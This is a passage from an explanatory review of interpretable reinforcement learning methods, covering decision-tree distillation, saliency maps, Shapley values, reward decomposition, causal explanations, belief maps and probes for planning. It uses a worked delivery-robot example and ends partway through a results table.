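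Controllers for robots with several joints are harder to copy into a small tree. On the half-cheetah task, where a simulated two-legged body has to run, Bastani and colleagues' tree earned a return of 4,014 against their network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied a stronger network and limited their trees to 1,024 leaves. Their tree earned 5,023 on half-cheetah against the network's 8,898, and 1,815 against 3,917 on a walking task. On pole balancing it earned 488 against 500. On one version of a lunar landing task, the tree outscored the network by 233 to 149, perhaps because the network had overfitted.

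The broadest comparison is by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. The copies almost always matched the original on simple control tasks, but performed worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games. Small networks tended to score highest on the simple tasks, and trees on the Atari games. No single type of policy offered the best compromise between readability and performance on every task.

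Some practical problems need only small trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) distils a heat pump controller into trees with 3, 7, 15 or 31 tests. Growing the trees step by step and letting some branches become deeper than others brought them close to the original controller's performance with fewer tests than a full tree needed.

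### When a tree stops being readable

There is no agreed size at which a tree becomes unreadable, but even a fairly small one can be hard to interpret in full. For the task of swinging up a pole, Vos and Verwer show a tree of 29 nodes and say it may be too large to interpret completely, though they could read parts of it. When the cart is far to the left, the tree moves it right, unless the cart is moving left and the pole is leaning far to the left and falling further. A matching branch covers the right-hand side. They do not explain the middle branch, which balances the pole. The best results need a larger tree, with 64 or 128 leaves (the paper gives both figures).

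A large tree may be readable one decision at a time. The 769-node Pong tree has at most 16 levels, so a patient person could trace any single move, but nobody could keep the whole strategy in mind. The tree therefore gives local explanations but not a usable global one.

Kohler and colleagues measure the two kinds of readability separately. They rewrite every policy as a plain program without loops or compact array operations. They use the time the program takes to choose one action to estimate the effort of following a single decision, and its length in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. They cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. These measures take little computation but can't show whether a person understands what the tests mean.

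Ringer and Tokic prune large trees by counting how often the policy visits each node and removing the least visited ones. They undo a removal if the return falls too far, because a rarely used branch may handle an emergency. On a lunar landing task with continuous controls, they cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its return fell from 90 to 78 per cent of the network's. Returns varied widely between test runs, and a tree of 121 leaves from the same process reached only 52 per cent. Even 32 leaves may be too many for most readers, and Ringer and Tokic didn't test their trees on people.

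### Is a post-hoc explanation good enough?

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. Their main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways that age and criminal history couldn't account for. Rudin and colleagues say this was a mistake, because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. A distilled tree could mislead the delivery robot's owner in the same way, by testing for red doors when the network responds only to the battery.

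Rudin and colleagues also reject the common view that readable models are less accurate. Krajna and colleagues take that view in their survey, where they say that building a policy in readable form lowers its performance. Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off, and that people who understand a model can find and correct its errors. They add that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is readable. COMPAS seems to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree with a couple of variables.

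Most of this evidence concerns predictions from tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of past offences. Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models usually lose some accuracy, and they list readable reinforcement learning among the field's unsolved problems. The half-cheetah results are therefore compatible with their position, but they show that small trees cannot yet replace networks in controlling complicated robots.

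Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that readable models are too rigid for complex tasks, especially those with several interacting agents, and that distillation is resource-intensive and scales poorly to complex models. They prefer to study the trained network directly, by measuring which inputs affect its output, looking for groups of neurons that carry out a particular function, or changing its internal activity to see how its behaviour changes. These methods don't require replacing the network or limiting what it can learn.

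In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, for example, Gross and Spieker (2025) follow a trained network through every reachable state relevant to a chosen safety property, and use a program called a model checker to calculate whether the property holds. They then measure how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons is correlated across those states, and use the correlations to identify influential neurons and clusters. The safety result is exact and applies to the network itself, not to a copy. The neuron analysis is less conclusive, because a correlation doesn't establish what a neuron does. The method also needs a model of the environment and a manageable number of states, so it too has trouble scaling.

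Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that direct methods can produce convincing illusions and that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare the results with. In the paper, they argue for a research programme but don't test whether direct methods give better explanations than trees.

Rudin and colleagues have the better case when an agent has a few meaningful state variables, as the delivery robot does. A small tree may work just as well, and because the tree is itself the policy, nobody has to check that the two match. Their case is weaker for agents that learn from cameras. Vos and Verwer avoided image-based tasks because a test on a single pixel explains nothing. Bastani and colleagues gave their trees the positions of objects instead of pictures, as did Kohler and colleagues. If a neural network has to find those objects first, part of the decision remains unreadable.

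### Plausible but false explanations

Krajna and colleagues warn that whoever supplies an explanation may also use it to deceive deliberately. They imagine a bank whose lending model relies on illegally obtained information or discriminates against certain groups. The bank gives a rejected customer a plausible reason that is consistent with everything the customer knows, so the customer has no cause for suspicion and loses the chance to challenge the decision in court. An explainer can do this whenever harmless reasons would have led to the same decision.

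Distillation makes such deception easy. A company could fit a tree only to cases in which its network behaves well, then present the tree as an account of the network. The tree would be accurate for all those cases. To detect the trick, an auditor would have to compare the tree with the network on cases of the auditor's own choosing. (Researchers can run a similar check on a policy graph, by letting a surrogate agent act from the graph alone.)

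When a company deploys the tree itself, the explanation is the policy, but outsiders still need proof that the company runs the tree it published. They also need to examine the variables closely, because a lending tree that doesn't include ethnicity as a variable may still test for a postcode that strongly predicts it.

### What an exact rule leaves out

If the delivery robot runs on a small tree, staff can find out what it will do in any state, including in a building without red doors. They can't tell from the tree whether that behaviour will turn out well.

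For that, they need to know how the environment responds. Bastani and colleagues could prove that their repaired tree never loses at simplified Pong because they also had the equations for the ball's motion. Their tree for the Atari version was just as exact, but they had no such equations for that game, so they could only calculate how much a state could change before the tree chose a different action.

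A rule also does not identify the agent's aim. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's example implies that two robots with different reward functions could follow identical decision trees.

The rule also doesn't show why training produced it. Verma and colleagues' program shows that the car aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the centre line and 0.40 elsewhere, but not why those numbers are better than 0.50 and 0.30. That depends on the reward, the training track and the network that guided the search. To get a more cautious driver, Rajabpour and colleagues changed the reward for speed, which does not appear in the program.

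## Explaining a decision from the present moment: input importance and reward parts

If the delivery robot runs on a small decision tree, staff can look up the rule behind a turn. They can still investigate what led to a particular decision when the robot runs on a large neural network. Some methods hide or alter parts of the input and measure how the network's output changes. Another method divides the expected reward for each of two actions into parts and compares them.

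### Blurring part of the picture

Suppose the robot steers by camera, and an engineer wants to know whether a red door made it turn back. The engineer can blur the door in the picture, run the network again and see whether the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this systematically to produce saliency maps. For each location in the picture, they calculated

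I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

I is the original picture and A is a blurred copy. M is a set of weights, close to 1 at the chosen location and fading to 0 further away, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. I′ is therefore the original picture with one blurred patch. The function u gives the network's score for each action, before the network converts these scores into probabilities. S is half the sum of the squared changes in those scores. A high S makes that location bright on the map. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because covering a patch with a grey square would add edges that the network might respond to.

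Suppose the network gives driving forward a score of 1 and driving back a score of 3, so the probability of driving back is 88 per cent. Blurring the door changes both scores to 2, which makes S equal to 1 and lowers the probability to 50 per cent. S would also be 1 if blurring raised both scores by 1, to 2 and 4, but the probability would stay at 88 per cent. A bright spot therefore shows that the scores depend on that region, but the choice may not depend on it.

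The maps changed how Greydanus and colleagues interpreted their agents. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. The researchers first thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the maps were bright around the agent's own paddle as the ball approached and dark almost everywhere else, even on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent was completely predictable.

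They also ran a test whose right answer they knew in advance. They added pixels to the top of each frame that revealed an expert agent's most likely move, and trained agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents had random pixels there. Nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the extra pixels. When 31 students compared one agent of each kind, the share who correctly judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent after they saw the maps. The students had all watched the plain videos first, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

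Saliency maps can also help with debugging. A weak Ms. Pac-Man agent's maps were dark on the ghosts it should have avoided. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that the agent lost no reward when a ghost caught it.

### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

In the Pong map, a dark ball means that blurring the ball had little effect in that frame. It doesn't establish that the agent had memorised a series of moves. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found many other conclusions that went beyond the evidence. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

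Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using a version of the Atari games in which experimenters can move objects and change the score. They trained agents on two games and made three kinds of map, based on blurring, gradients and masking whole objects.

The first claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the maps light up at the tunnel. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the bright spot should follow the tunnel when the experimenters shift the bricks sideways. But the spot faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

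The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, perhaps because the agent used the score to keep track of where to go next. To check this, the experimenters reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the brightness of the score stayed much the same. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27.

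The third test checked whether the agent playing Amidar watched for nearby threats, since enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements didn't support this. In the object-masking maps, the correlations between distance and brightness for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, and all five were close to zero when the experimenters moved the enemies. The blurring maps showed a weak link in recorded play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but it largely disappeared when the experimenters moved the enemies.

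Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. That seems right, although their results are a stronger criticism of how people read the maps than of the maps themselves. In Amidar, the maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it made the agent play worse, but they couldn't show how the agent used it. In Breakout, the map may have been accurate for the original frame. But the claim that the agent aims at tunnels covers many frames, including some with unfamiliar brick patterns, and one local explanation can't support it. The experiments also covered only two games and one training algorithm.

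A later study, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. It replaced learned numbers in the network with random ones, which ought to change the map. The blurring method's maps changed little when the experimenters randomised the output layer, which produces the action scores. Measuring the effect on one action's score, instead of on all the scores together, solved the problem. The example with scores of 2 and 4 shows why this distinction matters. The study supports using saliency maps with a better-chosen measure, but a map that passes this check can still mislead someone about the agent's strategy.

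### Dividing the credit among inputs

Blurring one region at a time can miss inputs that duplicate each other. If either a red door or a battery light is enough to make the robot turn, hiding one of them changes nothing, and both look unimportant. Shapley values avoid this by hiding every possible combination of inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide the payoff of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are features of the state, such as the battery level.

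The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where n is the number of features and the sum covers every set C of features that leaves out i. The function v(C) is the result when only the features in C are known. In practice, this means revealing the features one at a time, noting how much the result changes when feature i appears, and averaging over all possible orders. The credits always add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. A feature that never changes the result gets zero.

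Suppose the delivery robot, carrying a parcel in the hall, turns back whenever its battery is low, regardless of which door it is beside. In ten recorded visits, the battery was low beside a red door four times, low beside a plain door once, full beside a red door once and full beside a plain door four times. We want to explain why the robot turned back on one of the visits when its battery was low and it was beside a red door.

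With neither feature known, the probability of turning back is 0.5, because the robot turned back on five of the ten visits. Knowing only that the battery is low raises it to 1. Knowing only that the door is red raises it to 0.8, since the battery was low on four of the five visits to red doors. The battery adds 0.5 if we reveal it first and 0.2 if we reveal it second, for an average of 0.35. The door adds 0.3 if we reveal it first and nothing if we reveal it second, for an average of 0.15.

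The same method can divide other quantities. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour and a prediction of the outcome. The table shows all three for the robot, using the earlier values of 7.29 for turning back, 4 for driving on with a low battery and 10 for driving on with a full one.

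| What the credits divide | Neither known | Battery known | Door known | Both known | Battery's credit | Door's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning back | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Outcome: return if the robot has only this information here | 5.65 | 7.29 | 6.63 | 7.29 | 1.15 | 0.49 |
| Prediction: an observer's estimate of the return | 8.65 | 7.29 | 7.83 | 7.29 | −0.95 | −0.41 |

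The battery gets positive credit for the outcome because knowing that it is low lets the robot turn back in time. It gets negative credit for the prediction because the same knowledge leads an observer to expect a lower return.

Researchers have sometimes confused these quantities. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) criticises earlier work that explained an agent by applying Shapley values to its value function. Its example is noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, where a perfect agent always draws. The agent's predicted return is therefore zero in every position, so every square gets zero credit for the prediction, even when the agent must block a line or lose. When the three researchers instead calculated how hiding squares in such a position would change the agent's move and its result, the opponent's two marks in the threatened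 line received the most credit.

Even the right quantity can be misleading. The robot ignores doors, but the red door received a credit of 0.15 for the turn because red doors and low batteries tend to occur together. If they always occurred together, each would receive 0.25, and a robot that responded only to doors would have the same credits. In a similar example from Beechey and colleagues, a car follows the arrow on a road sign and ignores the distance, but the arrow and the distance get equal credit.

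The second method fills in the unknown battery level at random, regardless of the door. The door's credit then falls to zero and the battery's rises to 0.5. Beechey and colleagues generally prefer the first method, because mixing features freely can create impossible states, for which the network's output means little. But the second method is better for the red-door question, because a low battery beside a plain door is possible and the two robots would behave differently in that state.

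Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because n features have 2ⁿ combinations. Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is close to the limit for exact calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains additional networks to estimate the values. On a small code-breaking game with 53 states, the estimates were close to the exact values. Training also converged on a version with at least 280 billion states, but nobody could calculate the exact values to check those estimates. With this method, the explanation comes from another unreadable network, which may have its own errors.

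Even correct numbers need interpretation, and people can find a reason for almost any one. The 2023 paper gave a plausible reason why a taxi's vertical position contributed more than its horizontal position to the agent's performance. Two years later, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two. They warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning, and that users should test any interpretation of these values.

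### Splitting the reward

Neither a saliency map nor a Shapley value for the action shows what the agent gains by acting as it does. Reward decomposition addresses this by giving each type of reward its own Q-function:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c

Researchers originally used separate Q-functions to speed up learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used them to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. The explanation subtracts the parts for the rejected action from the parts for the chosen one. For the robot in the hall with a parcel and a low battery, the result is:

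| Reward type | Drive back | Drive on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 7.29 | 8 | −0.71 |
| Flat battery | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Total | 7.29 | 4 | +3.29 |

The robot accepts a slightly lower expected reward for a later delivery to avoid the risk of a flat battery. The totals alone would not show this trade-off.

All the parts have to describe the same future behaviour. Suppose the robot is at the dock with a low battery and leaves without charging. Its policy would turn it back in the hall, so leaving is worth 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. If each Q-function were instead based on the best behaviour for its own reward type, the delivery part would be 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, from driving on, and the battery part would be 0, from turning back. The total of 7.2 would include the benefit of driving on but not the risk. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore learn all the parts for the agent's one overall policy.

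With many reward types, the list of differences gets long. The minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the smallest group of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, plus enough disadvantages to show that every advantage in the group is needed. Suppose the robot's designers had added a reward of 0.1 for each step that ends at the dock. Turning back would then earn another 0.19, but the short explanation would leave this out because the 4 points for avoiding a flat battery already outweigh the 0.71 lost on delivery. That is enough for staff who want a quick answer, but an auditor looking for odd incentives should ask for the full list, which can reveal different rewards in two robots that behave identically.

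The method works only if the reward divides into meaningful parts. Krajna and colleagues give the video game Dota 2 as an example, with separate rewards for kills and assists. A single reward for winning has no such parts. Designers can also use the parts to diagnose training failures, as *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes for a broad class of algorithms that learn a policy and a value function together.

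There is some evidence that reward parts and saliency maps work better together. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes an experiment in which 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Each person saw saliency maps, bars showing the reward parts, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

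### Is reward decomposition reactive?

Krajna and colleagues' "reactive" label for reward decomposition is hard to defend, because the reward parts are expectations about the future. An explanation based only on the present would favour driving on, which has the higher immediate reward. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, also compare actions by their predicted future rewards, and Saulières classes the method as explanation by expected outcomes.

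Krajna and colleagues' label does, however, reflect a real limitation, because the table of reward parts contains no events. A member of staff can see from it that turning back avoids a flat battery, but not that the robot will charge at the dock and return. Shapley values for the outcome have the same limitation, since they also concern future return but only divide it among present inputs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) goes further than the table by predicting the outcome separately for each future time step.

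### Why local explanations don't add up to a global one

Averaging Shapley values of behaviour over many local explanations does not explain the whole policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's average credit is exactly zero when the average covers all the states an agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. In the ten visits to the hall, the battery's credit for turning back is positive when the battery is low and negative when it is full, so the credits cancel out even though the battery determines every turn.

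Beechey and colleagues get a global result with a different calculation, hiding a feature in every state instead of just one and measuring how much the agent's return falls. For the robot, this would show that the battery reading matters a great deal overall, but not when the robot turns back. Because the calculation averages over states the robot already visits, we would also learn little from it about a building with different doors. Some researchers instead pair local explanations with selected clips of behaviour, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) does with reward parts.

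## Explaining a decision by its expected consequences

A method that explains the delivery robot's turn in the hall by its consequences has to predict that the robot will charge at the dock, return through the hall and deliver the parcel. Methods get such predictions in different ways, which affects the questions they can be used to answer.

### Simulating the action the user expected

To answer "Why this and not that?", van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, simulate both courses of action and compare the results. They need a model of the transition function T. If nobody has one, a program can learn it alongside the agent. An explanation then takes four steps:

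1. Turn the user's question into an alternative policy.
2. Simulate the agent's own policy for a set number of steps.
3. Simulate the alternative from the same starting state.
4. Translate both paths into concepts the user knows, and report the outcomes that occur in only one of them.

In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. Classifiers recognise situations such as "next to a wall" and outcomes such as "in a trap", so the explanation can use these descriptions instead of coordinates and rewards.

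The first step is the hardest, because a question rarely specifies a whole policy. Van der Waa and colleagues add a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the agent's learned values, and Q_I favours the actions in the user's question. The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the present state, according to the weight

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

where d is the distance from the present state and σ controls how quickly the bonus fades. The simulated agent therefore follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its own policy.

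The choice of σ can change the explanation. Suppose the robot is at the dock with a parcel and a low battery, and someone asks why it charges instead of leaving at once. If it charges, it delivers the parcel in three moves. If the alternative of leaving at once lasts for one move, the robot leaves, turns back in the hall, charges and delivers in five moves, so leaving only wastes time. If the alternative lasts for two moves, the robot drives on from the hall, and its battery runs out one time in five. Both answers are correct, but the user may not know which alternative the program simulated.

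Randomness causes another difficulty. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step to get a single path. When the robot drives on from the hall with a low battery, the most probable result is a delivery, so comparing single paths would make turning back look like a mistake. They also allow outcomes to carry probabilities and mention building a Markov chain instead of the single path. The comparison can justify turning back only with one of these additions.

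In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and chose the ones that helped them most. They tended to prefer explanations of a whole strategy, with plenty of information, to explanations of a single action. The study did not test their understanding. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next move in their simple grid was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of one action seem trivial.

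### What the predictor has to have seen

Simulating the user's alternative requires a model of the environment that is separate from the agent's policy. Krajna and colleagues call such a model "disentangled" and a predictor tied to the policy "entangled". A disentangled model still won't help if its only data come from the log of a robot that always turns back on a low battery. It would be safer to fit the model to data from the robot's training, when it still tried driving on and sometimes ran out of charge.

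An entangled predictor can answer "What will it do next?" and often "What is it after?", since neither question requires information about actions the robot never takes. Users can also ask "why not" questions of a policy graph, which summarises recorded behaviour. Krajna and colleagues add that a method like that of van der Waa and colleagues helps only people who already have an alternative in mind, and that a poor question will produce a meaningless explanation.

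### Following a chain of causes

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a small causal diagram instead of a full simulation. Each node is a variable, and each arrow is labelled with an action through which one variable affects another. The researchers draw the diagram by hand. While the agent trains, a program fits equations that estimate how each action changes the variables.

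The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The diagram has nine variables and four actions. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which affects the number of soldiers the agent can train, which affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys. The agent is rewarded for destroying them.

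To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. If the chain is long, it reports only the immediate effect and the goal. For "Why didn't you build barracks?", it also follows the chain for barracks and compares the two. In the worked example, the agent has one supply depot, but according to the equations, building barracks would make sense with three. The program answers that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

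Madumal and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people predict an agent's behaviour. They recruited 120 people online and split them equally into four groups. One group only watched the agent play. Another also learned which variables each action was likely to increase. The third group received standard causal explanations, and the fourth received a more detailed version that included smaller actions.

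Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask why the agent did or did not take a particular action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action for each one. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
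| Standard causal | 10.90 |

The standard causal explanations worked significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either. The averages barely changed when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", so few people can have chosen it. The best group therefore made about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight, compared with 4.2 for the group without explanations, but still got many wrong.

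Participants also rated the standard causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable explanations, but their trust in the agent did not rise significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case a good explanation shouldn't have increased trust.

### Naming the later action

A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), begins by examining how people explain an agent's behavior in their own words. Thirty participants wrote 240 explanations, and many mentioned a later action that the current one made possible. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so it could train soldiers. The paper calls such a later action "distal" and the sequence an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For the delivery robot,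 turning back enables charging, and charging leads to a safe delivery.

The follow-up also identifies a serious weakness in the earlier method. The fitted equations describe how the environment responds, so they can show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. The newer method therefore fits a small decision tree to the agent's recorded choices and takes its reasons from the tree. It uses the hand-drawn diagram to remove reasons that have no causal connection to the action, and a recurrent neural network to predict the distal action.

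The tree predicted the agent's next action more accurately than the equations did on all six tasks. Its accuracy was 97 per cent for StarCraft II, 73 per cent for a lunar lander and 68 per cent for a two-legged walker. The recurrent network learns from the agent's sequences of actions, which makes it an entangled predictor.

A second user study had 90 participants and three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Every participant saw all three, with a different kind of explanation in each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

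| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy base | 38 | 50 or 53 (the paper gives both) | 60 |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Build something together with the agent | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal ones only in the third, where participants had to choose their own next action to support the agent instead of predicting what it would do. The paper leaves the reason for this large difference open. A likely reason is that a partner needs to know what the agent is preparing to do. For example, office staff who know that the robot is about to charge can keep the dock clear.

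### Learning the diagram from recorded play

Both of these methods need someone to draw the diagram, which becomes impractical in large environments. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the diagram from recorded behaviour instead. For every pair of variables, it estimates how a change in one would affect the next change in the other if the remaining variables stayed constant. It draws an arrow only if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates have the same sign.

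They tested the method on MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which each player controls many units. In one position, the program estimated that more ranged units on the blue side would lead to fewer heavy units on the red side. A few steps later, a new blue ranged unit destroyed a red heavy one. On a simplified version of the game, the learned model predicted 86 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 80 per cent for a decision tree. On pole balancing, the learned model predicted 91 per cent and the tree 94 per cent.

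Eight experienced players of strategy games also tried to predict what would happen next. They gave eight correct answers out of eight when they could see the causal diagram for the position, and four out of eight when they had Shapley-based values and could look back at earlier positions. The numbers are too small to establish much. One player at first thought two arrows in the diagram contradicted each other, because they showed each kind of unit reducing the other, but the arrows represented a trade-off in production.

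Experts still have to choose the variables, and the estimates are causal only if the list includes every variable that matters. If the delivery robot's list omitted the battery level, the program might identify red doors as the cause of the robot's turns. Zhang and colleagues state that their diagrams are meant to match the agent's behaviour over the recorded games, not to recover its internal reasoning.

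### Recording what the agent expected

An agent's Q-values depend on the outcomes it met in training but don't identify them. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove this in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with a forked path. Each branch leads to a reward of 2, so the Q-value at the fork is 2 in both directions, and nobody can tell from it which branch the agent expects to follow.

Yau and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of an agent's intended outcomes are impossible in general, but their proof supports this only for explanations that rely on values. Someone with the finished agent can still run the agent in a simulator and see which branch it takes. This predicts the agent's behaviour but does not recover the expectations that produced its Q-values.

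To preserve those expectations, Yau and colleagues train a second table, H, alongside the Q-values. They call it a belief map. For each state and action, it records how often the agent expects to make every later choice, with later visits discounted. After each step, the program updates it by

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. The term 1(s, a) adds one visit to the present state and action. The rule has the same form as the update for Q-learning, except that it adds up visits instead of rewards.

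Once training has settled, the delivery robot's map for turning back from the hall with a parcel and a low battery looks like this:

| Expected choice | Discounted visits | Reward | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive back from the hall, battery low | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge at the dock | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive forward from the dock, battery full | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive forward from the hall, battery full | 0.729 | 10 | 7.29 |

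The contributions add up to 7.29, which is the Q-value for turning back. Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-values always agree this way if both tables start at zero. Reward decomposition would attribute the same 7.29 to "delivery", but the map also includes the charge.

The map can help answer some "why not" questions, because it has a separate entry for each possible first action. After that action, the map assumes that the agent follows its own policy. It could show what the robot expects if it leaves the dock without charging and then turns back in the hall, but not if it leaves and keeps going. In a taxi-driving task, Yau and colleagues compared the best and second-best actions and found two different, equally good routes, which the Q-values alone would not have revealed.

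Belief maps have practical limits. The delivery robot has 12 states and 3 actions, so its complete map needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers. With 500,000 states, it would need more than two trillion. A neural network can approximate the map, but then the proof of agreement no longer applies. The map also adds up visits without recording their order, so a taxi's outward and return journeys overlap.

Yau and colleagues' blackjack experiment shows why a belief map can be more useful than a forecast. They compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games. The weaker agent's map showed too high a chance of exceeding 21 after taking another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. A simulation of the real game would give the correct odds, so it would not reveal this error.

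"Belief" overstates the map's role, because the agent chooses actions by their Q-values alone. The map records how those values arose.

### Searching for a plan inside the network

Some agents may represent future events in the network that chooses their actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers had not given it a separate model of the environment for looking ahead. Earlier researchers had found that agents of this type solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving, which suggested planning but didn't establish it.

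Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact could instead be "never" if the event won't happen. They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from the network's internal activity. After training on 3,000 games, the probes predicted both facts far better than similar classifiers given only the board. A probe given one square's activity had just 160 adjustable numbers, so it was unlikely to be working out the plan itself.

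When the researchers drew the decoded directions on the board, the directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the agent appeared to replace a short, blocked route with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

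A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plan. They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the network's activity to represent "never" along the short route and a move in the right direction at the start of the long one. A change counted as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made random changes of similar size. The table gives the percentage of successes in 200 puzzles of each type, for changes to each of the network's three layers.

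| Layer | Agent's route: planned change | Agent's route: random change | Box's route: planned change | Box's route: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
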